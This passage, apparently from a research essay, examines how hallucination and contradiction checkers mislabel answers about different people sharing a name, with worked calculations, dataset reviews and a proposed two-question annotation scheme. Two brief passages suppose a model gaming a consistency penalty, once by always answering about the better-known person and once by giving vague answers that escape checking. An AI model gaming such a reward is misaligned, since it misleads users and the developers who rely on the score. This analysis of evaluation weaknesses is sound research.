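The name and preceding text may also fail to identify one person. The first sentence of a description has no preceding text, so only the name can identify the subject. This was less of a problem in the test set, because its 30 subjects included Wikipedia titles such as "John Holt (author)" and "Corey Parker (actor)", but ordinary users seldom include such labels in their questions.

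#### Later methods

Later work still assumes that answers to one question are about the same thing. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* treats incompatible answers to the same factual question as a sign that the model has no stable belief. One part of *SelfCheck-Eval* scores an answer by how often its words appear across the sampled answers. If most samples describe the better-known of two people, a true answer about the other will contain rarer words and look more suspicious.

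### One name and two people

Suppose there are two people called Erik Holm, an architect born in 1921 and a footballer born in 1984. A user asks when Erik Holm was born, and a model answers "Erik Holm was born in 1921" once and "Erik Holm was born in 1984" another time. Each answer is true of one of the men. The label depends on the policy:

| Policy | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Always assume co-reference | Contradiction | One man has one year of birth |
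| Never assume it for events, but treat a repeated name as one person | Contradiction | One man is born only once |
| Never assume it for people or events | Neutral | Two men may share the name |
| Assume it unless something counts against it | Contradiction | Neither answer mentions anything that points to a second man |
| Allow a separate label for unclear reference | Ambiguous | The label depends on whether there are one or two men |

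If the answers had included "the architect" and "the footballer", the label would more likely be neutral, even under a policy of assuming co-reference by default. A program that shortens each answer to a name and a year therefore removes the details that would have prevented a false contradiction.

Now suppose the program draws 20 samples, of which 12 describe the architect and eight the footballer, and that the answer it is checking gives 1921. If the NLI model assigns a probability of 1 to contradiction for the eight mismatched samples and to entailment for the other 12, SelfCheckGPT's score is 8/20, or 0.4. If the model instead labels the mismatched samples neutral but gives contradiction one and a half times the probability of entailment, each contributes 0.6 and the score falls to 0.24, so labelling the samples correctly reduces the error but does not remove it.

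The semantic entropy is −0.6 ln 0.6 − 0.4 ln 0.4, or about 0.67, whether the NLI model labels the mismatched answers neutral or contradictory. The score would be the same if the model had information about only one Erik Holm and its uncertainty about the year produced the two answers in the same proportions. Grouping the answers by person before computing the entropy would distinguish the two cases, because the entropy for each of the two real men would be zero.

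The consequences depend on how the program uses the score. Mündler and colleagues' system edits a sentence to remove whatever conflicts with the alternative. For example, it reduced the statement about Freeman's birth to "William T. Freeman was born in the United States." The same kind of edit would delete a correct year from the statement about Holm. Their measure of lost information might not reflect the deletion, because it counts sentences that don't lead to contradictions rather than the details in them.

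A developer could also use the score as a training penalty. The model could then avoid the penalty by always answering about the architect, which would make it more consistent but no more accurate, and less useful to anyone asking about the footballer.

### When checkers disagree about the same pair

Two checkers that follow different policies will disagree about the Holm pair even if both read it correctly. In practice, they also differ in how many conflicts they notice. When Mündler and colleagues gave four models the same pairs of sentences by ChatGPT, the models found very different shares of the real contradictions:

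| Checker | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 91.3% | 82.1% |
| ChatGPT | 84.2% | 83.2% |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 95.3% | 45.8% |
| Vicuna 13B | 90.0% | 25.1% |

ChatGPT's and Vicuna's recalls differ by 58 percentage points, so the two models must have disagreed on at least 58% of the real contradictions. GPT-4 and ChatGPT have similar recall, but they could still have found different contradictions.

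Changing the prompt can have a similar effect. ChatGPT's recall fell from 83.2% to 54.2% when Mündler and colleagues asked it to reason step by step instead of giving an explanation followed by a verdict. The same model therefore labelled at least 29% of the real contradictions differently under the two prompts.

All of these models date from 2023, and the missed contradictions may not involve reference. Mündler and colleagues found that Vicuna often generated faulty explanations for why two sentences were compatible. The results still show that a contradiction count depends on the checker as well as on the answers, so counts from different checkers are not comparable.

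#### Reversing the order

Under a fixed policy, swapping two sentences should not change whether they contradict, but the order can change how a checker interprets a pronoun. Suppose a program pairs "Erik Holm, who designed the town hall, was born in 1921" with "He was born in 1984". When the sentence naming Holm comes first, "he" naturally refers to him, and the pair looks like a contradiction. In the other order, "he" has no earlier name to refer to, so a checker might label the pair neutral. Programs that split answers into claims can easily produce such pairs.

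SelfCheckGPT tests only one order, with the sampled passage first. Semantic entropy tests both, but only to see whether the answers entail each other. De Santis, Bonetti and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Human and Large Language Model Interpretation of Implicit Information*, used a stricter check, but on temporal relations between events. They asked language models whether one event came before, after or during another, and submitted each pair in both orders. They kept a relation only if the two results were consistent, such as "before" in one order and "after" in the other, and otherwise treated the events as unrelated.

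A similar rule for contradictions would report a conflict only when the checker finds one in both orders. This would filter out contradiction labels that depend on the order, such as those in the town hall example, but it would not help with the statements that Erik Holm was born in 1921 and in 1984. A checker that treats both statements as being about the same man will label them a contradiction in either order.

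### How a few mismatched pairs can outnumber the real conflicts

Even a small share of mismatched pairs can produce most of the reported contradictions. In a hypothetical example, a program compares 1,000 pairs of claims. In 900 of them, both claims refer to the same thing, and 50 of those 900 pairs conflict.

| Type of pair | Pairs | Share the checker flags | Flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same referent, conflicting | 50 | 90% | 45 |
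| Same referent, compatible | 850 | 2% | 17 |
| Different referents | 100 | 60% | 60 |
| All pairs | 1,000 | | 122 |

Only 45 of the 122 flags (37%) are genuine. If the program first removed the pairs with different referents, 62 flags would remain, and 45 of them (73%) would be genuine. Those pairs make up a tenth of the collection but cause 78% of the false flags.

The result depends heavily on the 60% rate. That rate is within the range of the trained models' errors on unrelated RefNLI pairs, but Chen and colleagues selected those pairs because an earlier model had got them wrong, so 60% is probably too high for ordinary answers. If the checker flagged only 10% of mismatched pairs, 45 of 72 flags (62.5%) would be genuine.

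If the other pairs stay the same and the checker flags a fraction *r* of *d* mismatched pairs, the fraction of all flags that are genuine is 45/(62 + *rd*). If the checker flags 60% of mismatched pairs, 29 such pairs would cause as many false flags as the 850 compatible pairs. A program can therefore improve its precision by removing mismatched pairs or by using a checker that recognises them.

The assumed rate of real conflicts also matters. It is 5% here, whereas Ritter and colleagues found 1.2% in Web text. However, repeated answers from one model may well conflict more often than Web pages do.

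Requiring the checker to find a contradiction in both orders would help somewhat if its errors in each order were independent. It would then flag 36% of the mismatched pairs, 81% of the real conflicts and almost none of the compatible pairs, and about 53% of the flagged pairs would be real conflicts. But a checker that assumes co-reference will tend to make the same mistake in both orders, so the improvement would probably be smaller.

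### When one contradicted claim decides the label

The errors matter more if one contradicted claim is enough to count a whole answer as contradictory. Huang tested a rule of this kind by splitting SNLI hypotheses into facts and labelling each fact against the premise. The rule labels a hypothesis as a contradiction if at least one of its facts contradicts the premise.

The rule is logically sound, because a premise that rules out one part of a hypothesis rules out the whole. But every extra fact gives the checker another chance to report a false contradiction. Huang compared the rule with adding up each label's probabilities across the facts, and with judging the whole sentence at once. The table gives the precision on contradictions.

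| Facts in the hypothesis | Hypotheses | One contradicted fact decides | Summed probabilities | Whole sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8,767 | 94.0% | 94.0% | 94.0% |
| 2 | 881 | 79.3% | 89.8% | 91.6% |
| 3 | 149 | 71.0% | 86.4% | 89.1% |

For hypotheses with three facts, the percentages imply that the rule reported 62 contradictions, 18 of them false. Judging the whole sentence produced 46, five of them false. The rule found all 44 real contradictions, while whole-sentence judging missed three. Huang summed the probabilities so that one mistaken fact would not determine the label by itself.

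SNLI's pairs come from a task about single photographs, so most of these errors probably don't involve mismatched referents. But the rule would also multiply errors that do. Suppose each claim in an answer has a 10% chance of being paired with a claim about a different referent, and none of the pairs really conflicts. With the checker from the earlier calculation, the chance of a false flag is 0.1 × 60% + 0.9 × 2%, or 7.8% per claim. If the errors are independent, the chance of wrongly rejecting an answer with *n* claims is 1 − 0.922ⁿ.

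| Claims in the answer | Chance of a false contradiction | Chance if every pair shares a referent |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 22% | 6% |
| 10 | 56% | 18% |
| 30 | 91% | 45% |

Independence is unrealistic here because an answer about the wrong Erik Holm probably has the wrong referent in every claim. If instead a tenth of the comparisons are between answers about different people and the rest are between answers about the same person, then with ten claims the checker would wrongly reject the answer in nearly all of the mismatched comparisons but only 18% of the others, or about 26% overall. It would wrongly reject fewer answers than under independence, but a true answer about the less common referent would almost never pass.

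### Real conflicts that a cautious checker misses

Not assuming co-reference also causes errors. Suppose there is only one Erik Holm, and a model invents a different birth year each time it is asked about him. A checker that always allows for two men with that name will label the answers neutral and miss the invention. It could label almost any disagreement neutral on the same grounds, including those the method was designed to find.

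The 73% figure above was calculated for a program that removes mismatched pairs perfectly. A real filter would also remove some pairs with a shared referent, particularly the conflicting ones, because a conflict looks like evidence of two referents. Suppose the filter removes 90% of the mismatched pairs, 10% of the compatible pairs with a shared referent and 30% of the real conflicts. The program would then report about 53 contradictions, of which 60% would be genuine. That is better than 37%, but the program would find only 63% of the real conflicts, down from 90%.

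Vague answers can also go unchecked. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) describes a system called Claimify, which looks for words with an unclear referent before it splits a sentence into claims. If the question and context don't make the referent clear, Claimify excludes the whole sentence, even if other parts of it are clear enough to check. This avoids testing a claim against the wrong person, but fewer of the claims would be checked in an answer full of unclear references. If a developer rewarded a model for having few contradictions, vague answers could therefore increase its reward.

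#### True claims that make a false answer

Another kind of error goes undetected when each claim can have its own referent. Chiang and Lee (2024), in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, asked models for biographies of people with ambiguous names and supplied Wikipedia passages that could be about several of them. One model wrote that Dick Hanley was born in 1936 and died in 1970. The birth date belongs to a swimmer and the death date to an American football coach. A reader would take the biography to be about one man, and read that way it is false.

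FActScore, a common measure of accuracy, splits a text into claims and checks each one separately. It gave the Hanley biography 100% because Wikipedia supports each claim for one of the two Dick Hanleys. Chiang and Lee's alternative groups claims that appear to be about the same person, then checks each group against a single person's page. A biography of John Hemming that combined three people scored 100% on FActScore and 71% on the alternative. In human evaluations of two models that often mixed people up, scores on the alternative were 8% to 16% lower than on FActScore.

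The error about Hanley is attributing a 1936 birth and a 1970 death to the same person. Comparing claims in pairs would not reveal it, since the two dates are compatible. The rule in *Atomic-SNLI* could miss it too, because it depends on an individual fact conflicting with the premise. Huang acknowledges that the rules assume the facts are independent.

#### Errors that every answer repeats

Comparing answers also fails when a model makes the same mistake each time. Farquhar and colleagues accept that semantic entropy is not suited to such errors. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) tested semantic entropy on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, and found an AUROC of 0.58 for distinguishing correct from incorrect answers, where guessing gives 0.5. Agreement between answers is therefore weak evidence that they are true, even when they clearly concern the same thing.

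### Whether one question means one referent

One could reply that answers to the same question share a referent by default. Someone who asks when Erik Holm was born normally has one man in mind, so a true statement about another man with that name is still the wrong answer. On this view, a program is right to report a conflict between 1921 and 1984, because at most one of them is the birth year the user wanted.

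This is a good defence of comparing answers to well-specified questions, and it also explains why the methods can work without explicitly testing whether answers refer to the same thing. Across the 30 combinations of tasks and models that Farquhar and colleagues studied, semantic entropy predicted wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.69 for entropy that ignores meaning. Semantic entropy would probably have done worse if answers to the same question had often concerned different things.

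But on this reply, the two answers about Holm show that the question was ambiguous, or that the model interpreted it in two ways. They don't show that either is false, which is what a hallucination detector reports. *Diversity is Not Ambiguity* (2026) makes a related distinction by calling a question ambiguous if it has valid answers that cannot both hold under one interpretation. "Tbilisi" and "Atlanta" are both valid answers to a question about the capital of Georgia, and they conflict only if "Georgia" means the same place in both. A question about how to organise a desk is not ambiguous, because its different answers are compatible.

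The default is also less safe than it seems when several people share a name. If 95% of a model's answers are about the best-known person and the rest are about one other person, the two answers will be about different people in 9.5% of pairs (2 × 0.95 × 0.05), close to the 10% in the calculation above. With an 80–20 split, the figure is 32%. Chiang and Lee's 500 ambiguous names had an average of 4.6 Wikipedia entries each, so questions about shared names are easy to write, but the collection doesn't show how often users ask them.

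Models could prevent some mismatches by asking which person the user means, but they rarely do, according to the title of *Knowing but Not Showing: LLMs Recognize Ambiguity but Rarely Ask Clarifying Questions* (2026). They could also attach an interpretation to each answer, as *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) proposes, so that a program could identify which answers to compare.

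Comparing only the answers can also hide differences in interpretation. *From Answers to Interpretations* (2026) examines how a model interprets a question separately from how it answers. The model interpreted a question about the *Memphis Belle* in different ways but gave the same answer for every interpretation, even though the ambiguity should have affected the answer. A program that compared only the answers would have found perfect agreement and missed the ambiguity.

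## How to label reference and compatibility separately

An annotator who labels two texts a contradiction has made two judgments, one about what the texts refer to and one about whether their claims conflict. The label doesn't show which of the two caused a disagreement between annotators. A dataset builder can keep them apart by asking two questions and recording both answers:

1. Do the texts share the relevant referent? (Yes, no or cannot tell.)
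2. If they did, could both texts be true? (Yes or no.)

The relevant referent depends on the claims. For a place of birth it is the person, and for the place where a boat sank it is the sinking. The answers combine as follows:

| Shared referent? | Both could be true if it were shared | Both could not be true if it were shared |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Compatible | Contradiction |
| No | Compatible | Compatible |
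| Cannot tell | Compatible | Contradiction if the referent is the same |

Five constructed pairs show how this works:

| First text | Second text | Shared referent? | Both true if shared? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 1972 Summer Olympics took place in Munich. | The 1972 Summer Olympics took place in Rome. | Yes | No | Contradiction |
| The Eiffel Tower opened in 1889. | The Eiffel Tower consists mainly of iron. | Yes | Yes | Compatible |
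| Cambridge, Massachusetts, dates from 1630. | Cambridge, England, dates from Roman times. | No | No | Compatible |
| A warehouse fire in Hull killed two people. | A warehouse fire in Hull killed nobody. | Cannot tell | No | Contradiction if it was the same fire |
| A nurse lives in Bristol. | A nurse plays the cello. | Cannot tell | Yes | Compatible |

With the usual three labels, the Cambridge and nurse pairs would both be neutral, although only the Cambridge pair would conflict if the referents were the same. The label for the fire pair would depend on the dataset's policy. Recording both answers lets users count the fire pair as a contradiction if they assume co-reference, or as neutral if they don't. RefNLI's "ambiguous" label marks such pairs but doesn't record what the label would be if the referent were the same.

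If a dataset also needs entailment labels, the second question can have a third answer, that the first text would guarantee the truth of the second text. The label for the pair about the tourist would then be "entailment if the city is New York".

Starting with the second question saves work, because the first matters only when the texts would conflict. But an annotator who has already noticed the conflict may take it as evidence of two fires. It is safer if a different annotator answers the first question with the disputed detail hidden, so that both texts read "A warehouse fire in Hull killed …". However, hiding the detail also removes evidence about reference, such as the huge difference in diameter in de Marneffe and colleagues' example about the moons.

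### Letting raters judge reference from whole documents

*PropSegmEnt* left raters to decide whether texts referred to the same thing and gave them more text to judge from. Its documents came in groups of three, either news articles about one event or Wikipedia pages about one entity, translated from different languages. Raters divided the sentences into separate claims, about 45,000 in all. For each claim, three raters then judged whether another document in the group showed it to be true, showed it to be false or did neither.

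Raters had to use both documents in full as context, and to rely on common knowledge but not on complicated reasoning. They also had to assume that both documents came from the same area and the same week. So the dataset drops the assumption that two texts describe the same event, but keeps a weaker one about time and place. Under this weaker assumption, "the mayor" in two local news reports is probably the same person.

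Only 0.2% of the raters' labels were contradictions. *PropSegmEnt* suggests two reasons: documents about the same topic mostly agree on the facts and differ in focus, and it is often hard to tell whether a claim concerns the same thing as the other document. The labels can't show which reason matters more, because raters would normally choose neutral both when they couldn't tell and when they saw no conflict.

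Most of the contradictions that raters found concern facts that don't change. In one, a document says the San Francisco 49ers joined the National Football League in 1949, when two leagues merged, but the claim puts the merger in 1950. There is only one such team and one such merger, so raters don't have to assume that both texts refer to the same ones.

The builders argue from this for a narrower definition of contradiction when texts may not share referents, but they leave the definition to future work. Limiting it to conflicts over unchanging facts would exclude many conflicts that people want to find, such as two reports that name different chief executives for the same company on the same day. The two-question scheme keeps these conflicts and marks them as conditional when the referent is in doubt.

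The raters agreed closely, with a Fleiss's kappa of 0.84 over the three labels, but this is almost no evidence that they agreed on contradictions. About 28% of the labels are entailments and nearly all the rest are neutral, so kappa would fall by only about 0.01 if raters went from always agreeing on contradictions to never agreeing on them. The test set had only 32 contradictions among 8,643 claims, so the builders merged contradiction with neutral when they evaluated models.

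### Two labels for each SICK pair

In their 2023 re-annotation of SICK, Kalouli and colleagues kept the co-reference assumption and stated it explicitly. Annotators first decided whether the subjects and verbs of the two sentences could refer to the same people and events. If not, they labelled the pair neutral.

Two further rules covered difficult cases. If the verbs matched but the subjects were opposites, as in "A woman is walking" and "A man is walking", the pair was a contradiction. If the subjects matched but the verbs differed, the pair was a contradiction only if the two activities were very unlikely to happen at once, as with fasting and eating but not walking and dancing.

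The team found that rules like these could not settle every dispute, particularly over the meanings of words, so they allowed two labels for a pair, one for strict logic and one for what an ordinary person would conclude. "A group of people is on a beach" and "A group of people is near the sea" are neutral by strict logic, because lakes have beaches too, but most people would infer the second from the first.

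The two labels separate strict from loose readings, not reference from compatibility. The "logic" label still depends on co-reference. For example, SICK pairs a sentence about a man, a woman and two girls walking on a beach with one about a man, a woman and two girls sitting on a beach. Kalouli and colleagues call this a contradiction by strict logic because the same people can't do both at the same moment. But it doesn't follow logically that the people or the moment are the same. A user who rejects the assumption of co-reference can't recover a neutral label from either of the two.

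Under the logic label, 699 pairs changed from neutral to contradiction, about one in eight of SICK's neutral pairs. Many of these changes probably come from the rule about reference, but the team recorded the type of difficulty for only 345 pairs and put just four of those under co-reference.

Annotators labelled 3,138 pairs by hand, and the logic and common-sense labels differed for 307 of them. Agreement on the logic label for these 3,138 pairs was 0.635 (Fleiss's kappa). The paper also gives 0.835 for the whole corpus, but the other two thirds of the pairs kept their original labels because logic-based programs had produced the same ones, so 0.635 is the better guide to how well people agree.

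Kalouli and colleagues also trained RoBERTa on the old and new labels. Even when trained on the new logic labels, it got only 57.2% right on the 575 test pairs whose logic label had changed, compared with 92% on the pairs whose label had stayed the same. This is better evidence that the changed pairs are inherently difficult than the low scores Kalouli and colleagues cite, such as the 19.5% RoBERTa got on them when trained on the original labels. A model that had learned the original labels perfectly would have scored zero on these pairs.

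### Rewriting claims so that they stand alone

The first question is easier to answer if each text makes clear who and what it is about. Researchers call rewriting a sentence to do this decontextualisation. *PropSegmEnt* cites the 2021 paper *Decontextualization: Making Sentences Stand-Alone*, by Choi, Palomaki and colleagues, for the idea. For example, "He moved there that year" might become "The architect Erik Holm moved to Malmö in 1950", with the name, place and date restored from the surrounding text.

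According to *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, a good rewrite must be understandable without the original context and keep the meaning the sentence had there. To evaluate claims, the paper uses a language model to identify questions a reader would still have, then write a fuller version that answers them using only what the source clearly states. If there is nothing to add, the claim was already complete.

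Other recent work puts more weight on keeping changes small. *FaithLens* (2025), which detects unsupported statements in model output, first has a model decide whether a claim can stand alone, and asks for the smallest possible revision if it can't. *Improving Zero-shot Sentence Decontextualisation with Content Selection and Planning* (2025) also prefers rewrites that stay close to the original, and warns that evaluations may wrongly penalise added information.

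Small changes make sense for readability, but the resulting sentence can lack information needed to compare it with another claim. "Erik Holm was born in 1921" reads well on its own, so a program that makes minimal changes would leave it alone. But a checker comparing it with a claim about the footballer of the same name also needs to know that this Holm was an architect.

#### How a wrong rewrite creates a false match

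Suppose a source contains the sentences "Anna Berg succeeded Karin Dahl as director in 1998. She was born in Uppsala." The second sentence is probably about Berg. If a program rewrites it as "Karin Dahl was born in Uppsala", the result will seem to contradict another text that correctly gives Dahl's birthplace as Lund. The same mistake could hide a real conflict with a text that gives Berg's birthplace as Lund.

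The error is hard to notice afterwards because the rewritten claim looks clear. A checker given "She was born in Uppsala" might answer "cannot tell" to the first question. After the rewrite, the same full name appears in both texts, so the checker has no reason to give that answer.

Instructions for rewriting can encourage such guesses. *FactReasoner* (2025), a system for checking the facts in long answers, gives a model worked examples. In one, the context is that a presentation covered various aspects of climate change, including sea level rise, and the statement to rewrite is "This was a key part of the discussion." The example's answer replaces "This" with "Sea level rise", although "This" could equally refer to climate change or the presentation. If another text says that the discussion hardly touched on sea level rise, the rewritten statement contradicts it, even though the original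 may not.

A program can reduce the risk by keeping the original passage with the rewritten claim, so that a later checker can read it. It can also leave the claim as it is and provide the context separately. *PropSegmEnt* did this when testing models on entailment, giving them the claim's whole document as well as the document they were comparing the claim with.

Restoring names also doesn't help when a name has no fixed referent. *Math Natural Language Inference* avoids pronouns without clear antecedents, yet still reports trouble with a pair of statements that differ only in saying "a small category B" or "a small category C". The two statements mean the same thing if the letters stand for any small category, but not if they name particular categories introduced earlier in the text.

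### Looking for a context in which both texts are true

A simple way to test a contradiction label is to look for circumstances in which both texts would be true, then check whether those circumstances involve a second referent. The two warehouse fire texts can both be true if there were two fires, so they contradict each other only if they describe the same fire. The texts about Shapour Bakhtiar's death can both be true only if the bodies lay undiscovered for a long time, which doesn't involve a second referent.

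Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2026), in *Explanation Generation for Contradiction Reconciliation with LLMs*, tested whether language models can find circumstances in which two seemingly contradictory statements are both true. In their opening example, Cassie hates coffee but buys it every day. Both statements are true if her job includes fetching coffee for her colleagues, so they are compatible even when they refer to the same person.

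The researchers took the 275 MultiNLI pairs in ChaosNLI whose most common label was contradiction. They kept the 195 that the language model Gemma 4 31B, acting as judge, also labelled contradictory. Thirteen models then wrote a one-sentence explanation for each pair. An explanation succeeded if it didn't contradict the premise and if the judge found that the premise and explanation together entailed the hypothesis.

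The best result was 62.56%, from GPT-5.6 Sol when it reasoned before answering, and the worst was 11.28%, from the smallest model. For every ten more of the 100 annotators who called a pair contradictory, the odds of success were about 13% lower. We would expect this if people choose contradiction when they can't think of a way for both sentences to be true.

The success rates depend on a judge that is only moderately reliable. Two of the researchers checked 104 explanations and agreed on 76% of them (a kappa of 0.43). The judge's kappa with each of them was slightly lower, at 0.39 and 0.37. But the judge accepted only 2% to 6% of the explanations that the researchers had designed to sound relevant without reconciling anything.

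This task is stricter than a test of reference needs to be. "They were different boats" shows that the two ocean sentences can both be true, but it would fail here because it doesn't make a sinking in the Atlantic likely. "Another boat sank in the Atlantic" would do that, but the instructions told models not to trivially repeat the hypothesis. That instruction may have discouraged the explanations that would reveal a reference-ambiguous pair. Chan and colleagues chose not to sort the explanations by type, so we can't tell how many relied on a second referent.

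Using such explanations to check labels has two other problems. Even the best model failed on more than a third of the pairs, so failing to find an explanation is weak evidence that none exists. Finding one may also show little, because a second referent is almost always possible. There could even be another Ruth Bader Ginsburg who was born in Boston. The annotator still has to answer the first question by judging how plausible the second referent is.

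### Detecting ambiguity before labelling

Jayaweera and Dorr (2025), in *From Disagreement to Understanding*, propose looking for ambiguity before assigning any label. A system would decide whether a pair is ambiguous, then identify the type of ambiguity, write out a version of the pair for each reading and label each version. This is a position paper without experiments. Jayaweera and Dorr knew of no system that identifies types of ambiguity in NLI pairs, and of no dataset annotated for this purpose.

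They mostly leave co-reference out of the proposal. Following Jiang and de Marneffe's categories, they class it as a gap in the annotators' instructions, which clearer guidelines could fix. By contrast, they treat a word with two meanings as an ambiguity in the text itself.

This is only half right. A guideline can settle which label annotators give the boat pair, but not how many boats sank. That uncertainty is in the text, as it is with an ambiguous word. The paper's first example takes reference for granted in the same way. The paper notes that "John likes Mary" and "John doesn't know Mary" might both be true if John admires Mary from a distance, but it doesn't mention that there could be two Johns.

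Their method would work well for reference if they included it. In the boat example, the system would write one version in which the same boat sinks in a single accident and another with two boats, then label the first contradiction and the second neutral. A reader could infer "contradiction if the referent is the same" from the two labels. The system would also have to write the versions correctly, with the same risk of error as in any other rewriting.

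### Two cheap checks

Whatever scheme a dataset or checker uses, two inexpensive tests can expose inconsistent treatment of reference.

#### Reversing the order

Swapping the sentences exposed inconsistent labels in SICK, and it can also expose inconsistent labels from language models. *Math Natural Language Inference* swapped sentences about category theory and found that 49 of 495 contradictions were not symmetric. The paper describes the total as five times 93 pairs, which would be 465, but the share is about 10% either way.

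The sentences came from mathematical abstracts, and the writers had tried to avoid unclear references, so many of the 49 failures may have nothing to do with reference. The researchers ran each test only once. A model that chooses its words partly at random can change its label when it sees the same pair twice in the same order. A fair test would therefore repeat the original order as well and compare how often the label changes in each case.

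Asking two separate questions makes a checker's inconsistencies easier to diagnose. The answers to "Do they share a referent?" and "Could both be true?" should each stay the same whichever text comes first. If only the first answer changes, the checker is inconsistent about reference, and if only the second changes, it is inconsistent about what the claims mean.

#### Inserting unrelated pairs

The other check is to add pairs known to concern different things and count how many are labelled contradictions. *Math Natural Language Inference* used a similar check to test whether models were ignoring the premise. It replaced the premise of all 279 pairs with "Right adjoints preserve limits" and gave the new pairs to four models. The models labelled between 96% and 100% of them neutral, and none labelled more than about one pair a contradiction.

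This is far better than the T5-large models' performance on RefNLI, but the new premise was much easier to recognise as irrelevant than a retrieved sentence that shares words with the claim. Useful test pairs should include near misses, such as claims about two people with the same name or two fires in the same city.

It also needs to be fairly large. If a checker reports no contradictions among 100 unrelated pairs, its true error rate could still be as high as about 3%, because the upper end of a 95% confidence interval is roughly 3/*n* when there are no errors in *n* trials. At that rate, it would report about 30 false contradictions among 1,000 such pairs.

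The right answer for human annotators depends on their instructions, since an unrelated caption can correctly count as a contradiction in SNLI. The students who labelled the sumo wrestlers were not all following the same rule, and inserted pairs are useful for detecting this problem.

### What separate labels cost

The most obvious drawback is the extra time. If annotators answer the compatibility question first, and answer the reference question only for the third of pairs that would conflict, they answer an average of 1.33 questions per pair. Checking reference can also take longer than comparing two sentences, because annotators may have to read the surrounding documents. Kalouli and colleagues estimated that their scheme, which uses a different pair of labels, takes one and a half times as long as a single label.

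Separate labels also lead to more abstentions. A program that warns users about errors can't easily act on "contradiction if it was the same fire". Reporting every conditional contradiction would mean assuming co-reference again, while reporting none would avoid many false alarms but miss real errors. The program could instead show both claims and ask the user which fire they meant, but only when a user is available to answer.

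Labelling reference and compatibility separately moves much of the disagreement to the reference question. Annotators who disagreed over whether the description of a fearful boy on a climbing wall contradicts that of a fearful boy on the ground will probably disagree over whether both describe the same boy. Recording two answers can also make overall agreement look worse. If two annotators match on 90% of compatibility questions and 75% of reference questions, and the mismatches are independent, they give the same pair of answers only 67.5% of the time.

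The instructions must also explain how much doubt an annotator needs before choosing "cannot tell", because few annotators would be as cautious as Chen and colleagues were about the coal port of Newcastle. Kalouli and colleagues concluded from their work on SICK that annotators will still disagree sometimes, however detailed the guidelines are.

Disagreement about reference is more useful when reference has its own column. If 70 of 100 annotators think that two reports describe the same fire, a user can take 0.7 as a rough estimate of the probability that they do, and compare it with a threshold that suits their purpose. A user can't do this with a 70–30 split between contradiction and neutral, because some annotators may have disagreed about something other than reference.
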